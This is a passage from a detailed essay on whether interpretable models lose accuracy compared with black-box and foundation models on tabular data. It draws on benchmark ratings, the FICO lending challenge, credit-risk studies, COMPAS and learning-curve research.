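On classification, the explainable boosting machine has a higher rating than the random forest and would win about two comparisons in three. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction, so an interpretable model has now overtaken his example of an accurate black box. But the explainable boosting machine would win only about one comparison in three against LightGBM and about one in 38 against LimiX-2. It does worse when the outcome is a number, and would then win only about one comparison in nine against LightGBM.

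Foundation models are still improving. Neuralk-AI reports that a newer version of LimiX-2 had an overall rating of 1,998 on 16 November, compared with 1,948 for the earlier version in October. The two ratings are only roughly comparable because the set of competitors had changed.

The readability of the additive entries is debatable. The explainable boosting machine in the table may include pair terms, and it combines several machines with different settings. Without that combination, its classification rating falls to 1,268, and it still averages eight models trained on different parts of the data.

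The October leaderboard has no optimal sparse trees or points scores. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen methods, including optimal sparse trees. The methods ranked in a fairly predictable order on regression, with explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for short formulas) at the top, but no method was consistently best on classification. An analyst who tries several interpretable methods on a classification table may therefore find one that does better than the explainable boosting machine, so a leaderboard with few such methods could overstate the gap.

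### Finishing last by half a point

A low rating is compatible with a very small loss of accuracy. In this invented example, each number is an AUC:

| Table | Foundation model | Boosted trees | Deep network | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| B | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| C | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.728 |
| D | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.841 |

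The additive model comes last on all four tables, so its average rank is 4 out of 4, and no Elo rating is low enough to predict its win rate of zero. But it trails the best model by only 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 points, an average of 0.5.

Suppose the additive model ties with the best model on A, B and C but loses two points on D. The average loss is still 0.5 points, while the average rank improves to about 2.1. The share of tables within one point falls to three in four, and the worst loss more than doubles. A lender whose data resemble table D would be worse off despite the model's much better average rank.

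A model's rank also depends on which other models are compared. If ten more networks all scored slightly above the additive model, it would fall from 4th to 14th place even though its predictions stayed the same. TabArena lists many methods up to three times, in default, tuned and ensembled versions, so an average rank is hard to interpret on its own.

Elo ignores the size of each win so that every table has equal influence and error measures with different scales aren't mixed, as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains. As a result, tiny but consistent differences can look large. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically train and combine many models, on 28 data sets. AutoGluon had the higher AUC on 18 of them and H2O on ten, a ratio equivalent to about 100 Elo points, but the average difference was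 0.34 AUC points. Measured by accuracy, AutoGluon won 24 to 4, equivalent to about 310 Elo points, but was ahead by less than 0.8 percentage points on average.

The choice of metric can also reverse the result. H2O had the higher balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the positive and negative classes, on 21 of the 28 data sets. It found more of the positive cases but also produced more false positives, so the two packages probably differ partly in the threshold they set for predicting a positive.

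Averages can hide large gaps too. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, on seven data sets. The best of three black boxes beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 1.5 to 19 points, with an average of 6.1 and a median of 3.6. The gap was less than two points on two of the data sets, so one could fairly describe the same results as a small loss or a large one, depending on which data sets one cites.

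A method's average rank may also hide how much its results vary between tables. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 data sets, gives linear models and random forests almost the same average rank on classification, 29.4 and 28.9 out of 41. But linear models have a much better harmonic mean rank (16.6 against 22.0), which gives more weight to very good results. Linear models must therefore have done very well on some tables and badly on others. This makes a linear model worth trying on an analyst's own table, despite its poor overall rating.

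### How many AUC points is the gap?

Improvability gives a rough estimate of the gap on TabArena. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Suppose the explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.800 on a table where every method has its average improvability for classification. Its error is 0.200, and the best entry's error is 22.1% lower, or 0.156. LightGBM would then have an AUC of about 0.807 and LimiX-2 about 0.837. With the same improvabilities on an easier table, where the explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.950, LightGBM would have about 0.952 and LimiX-2 about 0.959.

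On this estimate, replacing tuned boosted trees with an additive model typically lowers AUC by less than one point, which fits the claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy. The gap between the additive model and the best foundation model could be from about one point to nearly four.

These numbers are uncertain. The averages include eight tables where the error measure is log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A few easy tables can also have a large effect on the averages, because a tiny gain in AUC there removes a large share of the error. The comparison with the best of 99 entries uses hindsight, since the top entry usually comes first partly by luck. Erickson and colleagues release results for each data set, so researchers can directly calculate the average AUC gap and the share of tables within one point, which would be more useful to a lender than another Elo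 rating.

### What can tilt a comparison

Tuning helps boosted trees more than it helps additive models. With default settings, the explainable boosting machine has a higher classification rating than LightGBM, about 1,245 against 1,185. After both are tuned and ensembled, LightGBM leads by 114 points. A researcher who left both at their default settings would conclude that the additive model was better. (The choice of opponent matters too, since CatBoost with its default settings has a rating of 1,377, higher than any version of the explainable boosting machine.)

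The FICO comparison by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues may have this problem. A two-layer additive model had the highest AUC, at 0.806. Logistic regression had 0.801, compared with 0.789 for boosted trees and 0.757 for a random forest. The relationships in those data may be simple enough that trees have no advantage, or more tuning might have helped the trees. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

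Weak interpretable models bias the result the other way, by making the gap look larger. The 19-point gap in *XNNTab* is between XGBoost and an ordinary decision tree. An additive model or an optimal sparse tree might have closed part of it.

Ensembling favours black boxes because interpretable models become harder to read when they are combined. Erickson and colleagues found that TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP, the top three methods on their original leaderboard, would all have finished behind CatBoost without ensembling.

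The choice of tables matters as much as the choice of methods. Two well-known earlier studies, by Grinsztajn and colleagues in 2022 and McElfresh and colleagues in 2023, mostly compared boosted trees with neural networks. Only 12 of the 47 data sets in the 2022 study and 13 of the 196 in the 2023 one met TabArena's standards. Old collections often contain duplicates, very small tables, or images and other data converted into columns. In Breiman's comparison, the forest had its largest leads over single trees on letters and handwritten digits, which would probably also fail TabArena's standards.

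Leakage occurs when the training data contain information that would not be available in real use. If a loan table includes the number of calls from debt collectors, every method can predict default almost perfectly and the accuracy gap nearly disappears. If near-identical rows for the same borrower appear in both the training and test data, a flexible model can memorise them and the gap grows. A foundation model pretrained on real tables may also have been trained on the test data. Many of the current leading models avoid this by using only artificial tables for pretraining, but their developers can still choose between versions by checking scores on public benchmarks.

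Features designed by experts usually help simple models. A linear model cannot divide debt by income, so it benefits if someone adds that ratio as a column, whereas boosted trees can approximate the ratio with many splits. TabArena adds no such features, which probably makes its readable models look worse than they would with a specialist's features. The FICO table does include a column called ExternalRiskEstimate, which sounds like the output of another risk model. But the two-layer additive model relied little on that column, since its loss rose by only about 1% when the researchers scrambled it.

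Developers also tend to do well on tests they design themselves. Neuralk-AI's Seldon model ranked fourth on TabArena in November but second on the company's own collection of 124 data sets, behind another Neuralk-AI model.

### Whether networks can gain on noisy tables

Rudin's claim that neural networks cannot make noticeable progress on many noisy problems now looks too strong as a general statement about tables of data, given the results of foundation models. On TabArena's classification tasks, LimiX-2 would beat tuned and ensembled LightGBM in about 95% of comparisons. Seldon ranked in the top three on six of the benchmark's eight finance tables and first on two. One of those two was credit-g, the German credit data, on which Boner and colleagues found that a four-leaf tree matched the black boxes they considered.

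These are ranks, though, so the gains on the noisiest tables could be very small. TabArena's overall ratings also combine tables with different amounts of noise. There is some reason to expect smaller gains where the signal is weak, because Neuralk-AI and Cheng and colleagues both discard artificial tables whose outcomes the features cannot predict. Cheng and colleagues warn that this filter may leave their model less prepared for noisy real data, but they have not measured the effect.

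Neuralk-AI also tested foundation models on artificial tables for which the highest possible accuracy is known. In one, the outcome depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to eight questions is odd or even, with 5% of the labels flipped. This is a longer version of the rule about borrowers who changed either job or address but not both. Both Seldon models tested on it reached the maximum accuracy of 95.4%, while Kumo-Tabular reached only 67.4%. Single-feature curves and pair terms cannot do better than guessing here, and a decision tree needs 256 leaves to represent the rule. So a complex network can be far more accurate than the usual readable models even when the outcomes are noisy.

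However, Rudin's theory requires that the simpler class can represent the complex one well enough, which is not the case for this table. The rule can also be stated in one sentence, so a suitable readable model does exist outside the usual classes. Real tables seldom follow rules like this, and data on re-arrests probably contain much more than 5% noise.

A network might also gain on noisy data without finding a more complicated rule. With few rows, an algorithm that must choose one tree will often choose a slightly wrong one. A foundation model approximates an average over many plausible processes, which makes it less sensitive to chance patterns in the sample. Forests gain from averaging in a similar way. If averaging explains much of the foundation model's lead, a readable model might be able to reproduce most of its predictions.

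### Attempts to make the networks readable

Distillation would test that possibility. An analyst trains a readable model to match a black box's predicted probabilities instead of the original outcomes. If a borrower's true default risk is 30%, the recorded outcome of 0 or 1 differs from that risk by 30 or 70 percentage points, whereas a good foundation model might predict 32%. A tree or additive model fitted to such predictions has much less noisy targets, but it would also copy the foundation model's mistakes, and it still could not learn a rule that its class cannot represent.

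*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) keeps most of TabICL but replaces the final step with a weighted average of past outcomes. The network turns each person into a list of 512 numbers, and past borrowers whose lists are closer to the applicant's get more weight. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%.

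On 55 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, one version of this model, KernelICL-Gaussian, averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 83.05% for a single TabICL model and 83.33% for an ensemble of TabICL predictions. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, the difference from the ensemble would mean about 460 more wrong decisions. An applicant could find out which past borrowers counted most towards the prediction, but not why the network considered them similar, because only the model's final step is interpretable.

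*XNNTab* uses a sparse autoencoder to try to make the inside of a neural network readable. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active for any one row. Each unit is meant to correspond to something a person can describe. On the seven data sets, *XNNTab* was never more than 0.1 points of macro F1 behind an ordinary neural network, and on five it was slightly ahead. It trailed the best black box by 1.9 points on average and by at most 6.4. The paper classes the model as fully interpretable, but that depends on how accurate the descriptions of its units are. A lender could check a description by finding borrowers who fit it and counting how many of them activate the unit.

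## Evidence from lending, criminal justice and medicine

Average results over 51 unrelated data sets may be of little use to a particular lender or hospital, so advocates of interpretable models also rely on examples from lending, criminal justice and medicine. The evidence from lending is the most detailed, and it is mixed. An interpretable model matched every black box that researchers tried on the FICO data, but plain logistic regression did worse than the best black box on each of 14 other loan data sets.

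### The readable entry in the FICO challenge

FICO's 2018 competition asked researchers to build a black box and explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes that model in detail. The data cover about 10,000 homeowners who applied for credit secured on their homes. The outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

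The team's two-layer additive model works in three steps:

1. It cuts each feature into ranges and gives points for each. One feature is a risk estimate from an outside source, where higher is safer. A borrower gets 0.768 points for an estimate below 81, another 0.595 if it is also below 76, 0.748 more below 71 and 0.782 more below 64. Everyone with a recorded estimate then loses 1.094 points. An estimate of 33 therefore gives 1.799 points, and an estimate of 73 gives 0.269.
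2. It sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. It adds up the points in each group and converts the total into a probability of default.
3. It combines the ten probabilities in a weighted sum and converts the result into a final probability.

The model never assigns negative points for falling below a threshold, so a better risk estimate cannot raise the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues say lenders need this property for legal reasons. Most of the black boxes they tested do not guarantee it.

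They compared the methods on ten test samples, using both the original columns and their own ranges. The table shows the average AUC.

| Model | Original columns | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 0.763 | 0.789 |
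| Single CART tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

Parikh repeats three of these scores as evidence that readable models match black boxes: 0.757 for the random forest, 0.792 for the neural network and 0.801 for logistic regression. They agree with the table in Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, which reproduces scores from the right-hand column but leaves out XGBoost. When XGBoost is included, logistic regression and the best tree ensemble have nearly equal scores.

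Not every readable model did well. Dash and colleagues entered a short yes-or-no rule that was 71.1% accurate, less than three percentage points below the two-layer model. Its AUC was only 0.621, because it cannot rank borrowers who get the same answer.

FICO ranked the two-layer model first in its own evaluation and gave it a prize. Chen and colleagues put an interactive version online but do not report that any lender used it.

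### Whether the black boxes were at their best

Chen and colleagues do not mention tuning the competing methods when they describe the experiment, and the scores suggest that some needed it. The random forest did worse than a single CART tree on both versions of the features, which is unusual. XGBoost can choose its own thresholds, yet it gained 1.8 points from the ranges, so it was probably overfitting the original columns.

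Logistic regression gained even more, 3.0 points. Ranges let it represent curved relationships. They probably also helped with missing values, which FICO coded as −7, −8 and −9, because a linear model treats such codes as very low measurements.

A well-tuned ensemble might therefore have scored higher than the additive model, but there is little sign that the difference would have been large. XGBoost, logistic regression, the best neural network and the additive models all scored between 0.800 and 0.806 on the same ranges.

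### Fourteen other lending data sets

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default data sets, which did not include FICO's. The data sets had between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers and between 8 and 2,986 features. The researchers tuned the conventional methods with 20 trials each and left the foundation models at their default settings.

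TabPFN-3, a recent version of TabPFN, had the highest average AUC, at 0.764. CatBoost averaged 0.750, the random forest 0.739 and logistic regression 0.715. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 data sets and logistic regression on all of them.

To see what the five-point gap might mean, take a lender with 100,000 applicants, of whom 22,000 would default, close to the average rate in these data. Applying each method's average precision (the share of flagged borrowers who default) and recall (the share of defaulters it flags) gives these rough numbers:

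| | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 14,300 | 14,400 | 14,800 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 23,600 | 18,300 | 17,400 |

Replacing logistic regression with TabPFN-3 would prevent about 6,200 refusals of reliable borrowers and about 600 bad loans. Switching to CatBoost would already give reliable borrowers most of that benefit. These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine averages from very different loan portfolios. Baesens and colleagues also set each method's threshold to maximise a score that balances precision and recall, whereas a lender would weigh the cost of a bad loan against the profit from a good one.

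Logistic regression is also not the best readable model. Baesens and colleagues didn't test additive models or scorecards with ranges. If ranges raised logistic regression's average AUC by three points, as they did on the FICO data, logistic regression would trail CatBoost by about half a point and TabPFN-3 by about two. Those gaps would be consistent with TabArena's estimates. However, the gain on FICO may be unusually large because of the dataset's codes for missing values.

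Three of the data sets had more than 99 features, which the researchers reduced to at most 99 weighted combinations of the original features. A logistic regression on such combinations is hard to interpret, so on those data sets it is a poor substitute for an interpretable model.

Logistic regression did better than both black boxes on one measure, how closely the predicted default rate matched the actual rate. A bank needs to know roughly how many of its loans will default, as well as which ones are riskiest. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, and CatBoost predicted too many, by an average of 1.27 points. Logistic regression's average error was 0.08 points. With 100,000 loans, TabPFN-3's error would mean about 1,400 more defaults than the bank expected. Baesens and colleagues point out that banks can correct such errors in a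 separate step, so they are a smaller problem than poor ranking would be.

### Predicting the loss after a default

In the same study, black boxes had their clearest advantage in predicting how much of the outstanding debt a lender loses when a borrower defaults. Banks use these predictions to decide how much money to hold in reserve. Across seven data sets of 594 to 58,862 loans, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%.

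If each defaulting borrower owed $10,000, linear regression's prediction of the loss would be wrong by about $2,130 on average, compared with $1,730 for CatBoost and $1,550 for TabPFN-3. This gap could matter to a bank with thousands of defaults a year.

Linear regression is again a weak representative of readable models. Many lenders recover either nearly all of a debt or almost none of it, so losses cluster near 0% and 100%, and a straight line fits them badly. A small decision tree that first separates secured loans from unsecured ones might do much better, but the study did not include single trees.

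### Re-arrest and the COMPAS data

American courts use COMPAS in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, but the three-rule list from CORELS predicts re-arrest about as well. In tests by Boner and colleagues and by Ewald and colleagues, small decision trees were also nearly as accurate as trained black boxes on the COMPAS data, which cover about 5,000 defendants.

One likely reason for these results is that nobody can predict re-arrest very accurately from such records. Suppose half of the defendants have a 30% chance of re-arrest and the other half have a 60% chance. A rule that predicts re-arrest only for the second half is right 65% of the time. If the records hold no further information, no model can be more accurate than this rule, which needs only one question about each defendant.

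Accuracy can also hide a model's advantage. Suppose a black box separates the second half into two equal groups, one with a 50% risk and one with a 70% risk. The best accuracy is still 65%, because predicting re-arrest is at least as accurate as predicting no re-arrest for both groups. But the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.68, and a court that can supervise only a quarter of the defendants can now identify the quarter with the highest risk. Algorithms such as CORELS and TreeFARMS count errors, so a comparison based on their usual measure can miss this kind of difference.

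Keeping COMPAS secret has also led to mistakes. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues call this reasoning faulty, but add that the role of race in COMPAS remains unclear. A published formula would have shown what that role was, regardless of how accurate the formula was.

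Rudin, Zhong and colleagues write that the criminal justice system often uses simple, readable points-based models to predict re-arrest. They cite three studies in which such models did as well as complex ones, but they do not give the performance figures.

### Medicine

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues claim that even logistic regression is often hard to beat when each column of the data is meaningful on its own, in medicine as well as other fields. They cite a 2019 paper by Christodoulou and colleagues in support. The claim assumes that the analyst first does some minor data preparation, which can matter considerably. On the FICO data, preparing the columns raised the AUC of logistic regression by three points, more than the difference between most of the methods.

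Rudin, Zhong and colleagues extend the argument about noise to predicting hospital readmission and death. This is plausible, but the amount of noise probably differs greatly between, say, predicting death within an hour and within a year, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

Small medical data sets cannot settle whether interpretable models lose much accuracy. Breiman's hepatitis example has 155 patients, so the standard error on each model's error rate is nearly three percentage points. The random forest's 3.4-point lead over the one-variable regression is therefore weak evidence either way.

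The choice of patients can also distort a comparison. The 2021 survey describes a case from fertility treatment, where clinics use black-box models to choose embryos. One such model had a high reported AUC, but the test sample included many embryos whose outcome was obvious.

The same practice can hide an accuracy gap. Suppose that on 100 viable and 100 non-viable embryos, all hard to judge, a readable model has an AUC of 0.70 and a black box has 0.74. Suppose 100 more embryos are then added, so clearly non-viable that both models rank them below every viable one. Half of the pairs of a viable and a non-viable embryo are now easy, so the AUCs rise to 0.85 and 0.87. The gap has fallen from four points to two, although neither model has changed and doctors only need help with the hard cases. A hospital that tests a risk score on all its patients, including the obviously healthy ones, could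 underestimate the gap in the same way.

### Records that nobody has summarised

The FICO columns include the average age of a borrower's accounts and the percentage that were never overdue. Somebody had already summarized years of account records in a few meaningful numbers. A bank's log of card payments and a hospital's notes on a patient have not been summarized this way.

Rudin and colleagues accept this limit. Their survey separates tabular data, where every column is useful on its own, from raw data such as images, time series and unprocessed medical records. They say neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data. A comparison that starts from a finished table therefore leaves out any advantage a network might gain from using the original records directly. If the table omits useful information from those records, a scorecard and a boosted ensemble may perform similarly because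 neither has access to it.

Credit researchers have found useful information outside the usual tabular data. Baesens and colleagues mention work by Óskarsdóttir and Bravo, who found in 2021 that data on the connections between borrowers can improve predictions substantially. Other researchers have used text. Part of the gain comes from the new information, so these results don't clearly favor black boxes. An analyst could, for example, count how many of an applicant's business partners have defaulted and add that number to a scorecard. To measure the accuracy gap, researchers would have to compare the black-box model with the best scorecard experts could build from the same records.

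### How the best-known cases were chosen

FICO chose the data set, and according to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, the organisers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed for it. This makes the result more convincing than a success on a data set that Rudin's team had selected itself.

However, the data suited a readable model. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), a workshop paper about the entry, the team wrote that it was most important that each of the 23 features was itself interpretable. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the default rate in the data, one half, reflects how FICO sampled borrowers and not a real loan portfolio. Chen and colleagues add that the applicants had already been screened for high risk, which probably removed many of the easy cases.

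Rudin, Zhong and colleagues find this difficulty encouraging, because if interpretable models do well on such a hard data set, they may do well on many others. But a data set can be hard because its outcomes are noisy, and their own theory predicts that simple models do best on noisy data. A data set that follows a complicated rule with little noise would be a harder test for an interpretable model, even if every method were more accurate on it.

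In her long experience, Rudin has not found a high-stakes case that needed a black box. But she wrote in 2025 that she had worked extensively on noisy problems, so this is good evidence about such problems and weaker evidence about high-stakes decisions in general.

Even if black boxes were usually better, it would be easy to find a few data sets where a readable model does just as well. Suppose the best black box leads the best readable model by an average of 1.5 AUC points across lending data sets, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the leads follow a bell curve, the readable model still matches or beats the black box on about 16 of every 100 data sets. An advocate of readable models could report only those 16, and a critic could report only the 16 or so where the black box leads by three points or more.

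The 14 data sets in Baesens and colleagues' study are less open to this objection, because the researchers collected them to test foundation models, not to argue about interpretability. The researchers also note that several studies of interpretable credit models found little or no loss of accuracy. Running a tuned additive model on the same 14 data sets would show whether the FICO result is typical of lending.

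## Whether the accuracy gap grows with more data

The FICO data cover about 10,000 borrowers and the COMPAS data about 5,000 defendants. A large bank may have records on millions of customers. Flexible models usually gain more from extra data than simple ones do, so an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box on 10,000 rows could be less accurate on a million.

### Two sources of excess error

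Noise in the outcomes causes some error that no model can remove. Statisticians split the rest, called excess error, into two parts. Approximation error is what would remain if the analyst had unlimited data and could pick the best model in the class. Estimation error is the additional error from having to pick a model using a limited sample. Let E* be the lowest error that any model could achieve, E_F the lowest in the class F, and E(f̂) the error of the model that the analyst actually trains. Then

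E(f̂) − E* = (E_F − E*) + (E(f̂) − E_F)

The first bracket is the approximation error, which does not depend on the number of rows. The second is the estimation error, which normally shrinks towards zero as the number of rows grows.

Suppose a simple class has an approximation error of 0.01 and an estimation error of 20/n, where n is the number of training rows. A flexible class has no approximation error, but its estimation error is 200/n. Their excess errors are:

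| Training rows | Simple class | Flexible class | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0300 | 0.2000 | Simple, by 0.1700 |
| 10,000 | 0.0120 | 0.0200 | Simple, by 0.0080 |
| 18,000 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | Tie |
| 100,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0020 | Flexible, by 0.0082 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | Flexible, by 0.0098 |

On a table the size of FICO's, the simple class would be more accurate. With 100,000 training rows, the flexible class would be more accurate, and a lender using the simple class would make about 820 more wrong decisions per 100,000 applicants. But the flexible class's advantage in accuracy can never exceed 0.01, and going from 100,000 rows to a million adds only 0.0016 to it. If the true rule belongs to the simple class, that class has zero approximation error and the flexible class never becomes more accurate.

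Label noise raises the number of rows at which the model classes tie in accuracy. If 20% of labels flip at random, the approximation error shrinks from 0.01 to 0.006, so the classes tie at 30,000 rows even if the estimation errors stay the same. Noise usually makes estimation harder too, which would raise the number further.

### Which ties survive more data

Parikh sorts the reasons why many models perform equally well into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

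Statistical ties arise because the sample is small or noisy. An analyst can rarely distinguish two models half a point apart with 1,000 test cases, but can easily do so with a million. Parikh concludes that this kind of multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data. However, a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance need not shrink to a single model. In the example, the best simple model is always 0.01 behind the best flexible one, so it belongs to their joint Rashomon set at θ = 0.01 but not at θ = 0.005, however many rows there are. With enough data, the lender can measure the gap accurately and only has to decide whether it matters.

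More data also weakens part of the argument that noise favors simple models. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, Semenova and colleagues' upper limit on the gap between training and test error was 8.2 points. With 100,000 cases and everything else unchanged, it is 0.7 points. An analyst with that much data has less overfitting to correct, and so less reason to choose a simpler class of models. But noise also shrinks the real differences between models, and more data does not reduce that effect.

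Structural ties in accuracy between models remain however much data the analyst collects. Some arise because a neural network's loss has many low points, so training from different starting weights produces different networks with about the same accuracy. A layer of ten units can also be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's predictions. These ties are between black boxes, so they are not evidence that an interpretable model would be as accurate.

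Other structural ties come from unrecorded variables. If only the missing variable could distinguish two explanations of why people default, both fit equally well however many rows the dataset has. For prediction, the missing variable acts as noise, which helps simple models come close to the accuracy of complex ones until someone adds that variable to the data.

Procedural ties come from the analyst's choices, such as which model class to search. Parikh points out that a class without the true model often contains many models that approximate it about equally well. Thousands of nearly tied sparse trees may therefore all miss the same pattern. More data would not reduce the approximation error of their class, and a black box could outperform all of them.

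### Learning curves

Researchers measure the effect of more rows by training each method on larger and larger samples of the same table and plotting its test performance. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) plots these learning curves for 36 tables. The curves often crossed, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and decision trees ahead on large ones. Logistic regression was the better choice where signal was hard to separate from noise, which fits the argument about noisy outcomes.

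Perlich and her co-authors also suggested that logistic regression had beaten trees in an earlier comparison partly because tables in the UCI repository are small. Semenova's 38 data sets came from that repository, so their size may have favoured simple models too. (Trees are readable only while they are small, and a tree trained on hundreds of thousands of rows can have thousands of leaves.)

Medical statisticians measure the amount of data in events per variable, the number of patients who have the outcome divided by the number of features. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) reports that logistic regression becomes stable at 20 to 50 events per variable, while random forests, support vector machines and neural networks may need more than ten times as many. For a lender whose model has ten features and whose borrowers default 5% of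 the time, 50 events per variable means 10,000 borrowers, and 500 means 100,000.

Their large data sets were partly artificial. They copied each patient between 6 and 20 times before dividing the data into development and validation halves, so copies of one patient could appear in both. A model could therefore score well by memorising patients, which makes the forest's AUC of up to 0.988 hard to trust. Real small data sets can show a similar pattern, though. In *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy*, a study of 738 patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.830 on external data and XGBoost had 0.792. The tree ensembles had almost perfect scores on the training data.

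Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, used 16 tables of 70,000 to 1,000,000 rows to measure how many rows each method needed to come within two points of the AUC it reached on the full table. The median was 696 rows for logistic regression, 3,404 for random forests, 9,960 for XGBoost and 12,298 for a small neural network. On the full tables, XGBoost's AUC was an average of 2.8 points higher than logistic regression's.

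On one of the heart disease tables, with 394,509 rows, XGBoost seems to have overtaken logistic regression as the data grew. XGBoost reached an AUC of about 0.795 with 30,500 rows. Logistic regression had already reached 0.789 with 6,800 rows and finished at 0.809, so it was probably ahead at 30,500. On the full table, XGBoost led by 0.815 to 0.809. Its lead was also below 0.01 on three other tables with more than 100,000 rows, so having many rows is not enough to produce a large gap.

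On other tables XGBoost led by as much as 9.5 points, but comparing these leads with the tables' sizes would be a mistake because eight of the tables are artificial, generated from smaller real ones, and these probably include the seven with exactly a million rows. Silvey and Liu also left XGBoost at its default settings. They acknowledge that tuned ensembles can do well with fewer than 5,000 rows, so tuning would probably make the curves cross earlier.

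Other learning curves come from a course in which 127 graduate students each ran the same experiment on three of 18 tables. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, fits them with the formula

error = aN^(−b) + c

Here N is the number of training rows and, for yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The floor c contains noise as well as approximation error. Noise limits every method equally on the same table, so a difference between two floors reflects a difference in approximation error. The fitted formulas imply that boosted trees lead logistic regression by the following numbers of AUC points:

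| Data set | 1,000 rows | Full training set | Unlimited rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (about 36,000 training rows) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Bank marketing (about 36,000) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Online shoppers (about 9,900) | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

With more data, the lead of boosted trees over logistic regression grows slightly on two datasets and shrinks on the third. On the income data, boosted trees are already ahead at 1,000 rows, and additional data can reduce estimation error more for logistic regression than for boosted trees.

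Real curves also flatten more gradually than the ones in the worked example, where ten times as many rows cut the estimation error to a tenth. With the exponents Ding fits across tables, the same reduction takes about 63 times as many rows for boosted trees and 26 times as many for logistic regression.

These estimates are rough. For a diabetes table with only 768 rows, the fitted floor for boosted trees is zero, which would mean perfect predictions with enough data. The students' exponents differed by about 14% on average, although they used the same random seed. Some curves do not fit the formula. For example, the error of ridge regression on California house prices rose for a while as rows were added. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, shows that such irregularities are more common than researchers had thought. Ding also kept the default settings at every sample size, so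 a larger ensemble might have a lower floor.

Sometimes no gap appears even when the flexible model has plenty of data. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* compared XGBoost with logistic regression on American trauma records. Logistic regression became stable at 25 events per parameter, while XGBoost needed 1,000. Even then, their rates of sending patients to the wrong level of care hardly differed.

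Sorting a benchmark's tables by size would be a weaker test, because large tables differ from small ones in other ways. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* notes that analysts often lack systematic evidence on how the performance of interpretable models changes with sample size. The learning curves above stop well short of the hundreds of millions of rows a card company might have. Ding's largest table has 53,940 rows.

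### More columns and raw records

A company that collects more data usually adds columns as well as rows. Extra rows mainly reduce estimation error, but new columns change the prediction problem, because they can remove noise and make the best rule harder for a small model to represent.

In the earlier job-and-address example, every method is right half the time until someone adds the address column. A suitable black box can then reach 100% accuracy, but an additive model with one curve per feature can reach at most 75%, for example by predicting default for everyone who changed job, address or both. This gap appears even though the number of rows stays the same. A four-leaf tree also reaches 100%, so the analyst can close the gap by choosing a different type of interpretable model.

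Extra features can also make a readable model harder to build. Going from 23 features to 230 raises the number of possible terms that combine two features from 253 to 26,335. In Silvey and Liu's data, each additional feature was associated with logistic regression needing about 5% more rows. At that rate, ten more features would require about 70% more rows.

Adding columns often helps little. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.734. Adding body measurements raised it by 1.6 points, and adding blood pressure and blood tests as well brought the gain to only 1.8 points in total. Logistic regression levelled off at about 1,100 training rows, so neither more rows nor more columns of this kind would have helped much.

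With raw records, such as a log of card payments, the number of rows matters more. A scorecard can use only the summaries that somebody thinks of. A neural network can learn its own summaries from the log, but it probably needs data from a great many customers to learn good ones. The gap could be absent with 5,000 customers and substantial with 50 million.

### Letting the readable model grow

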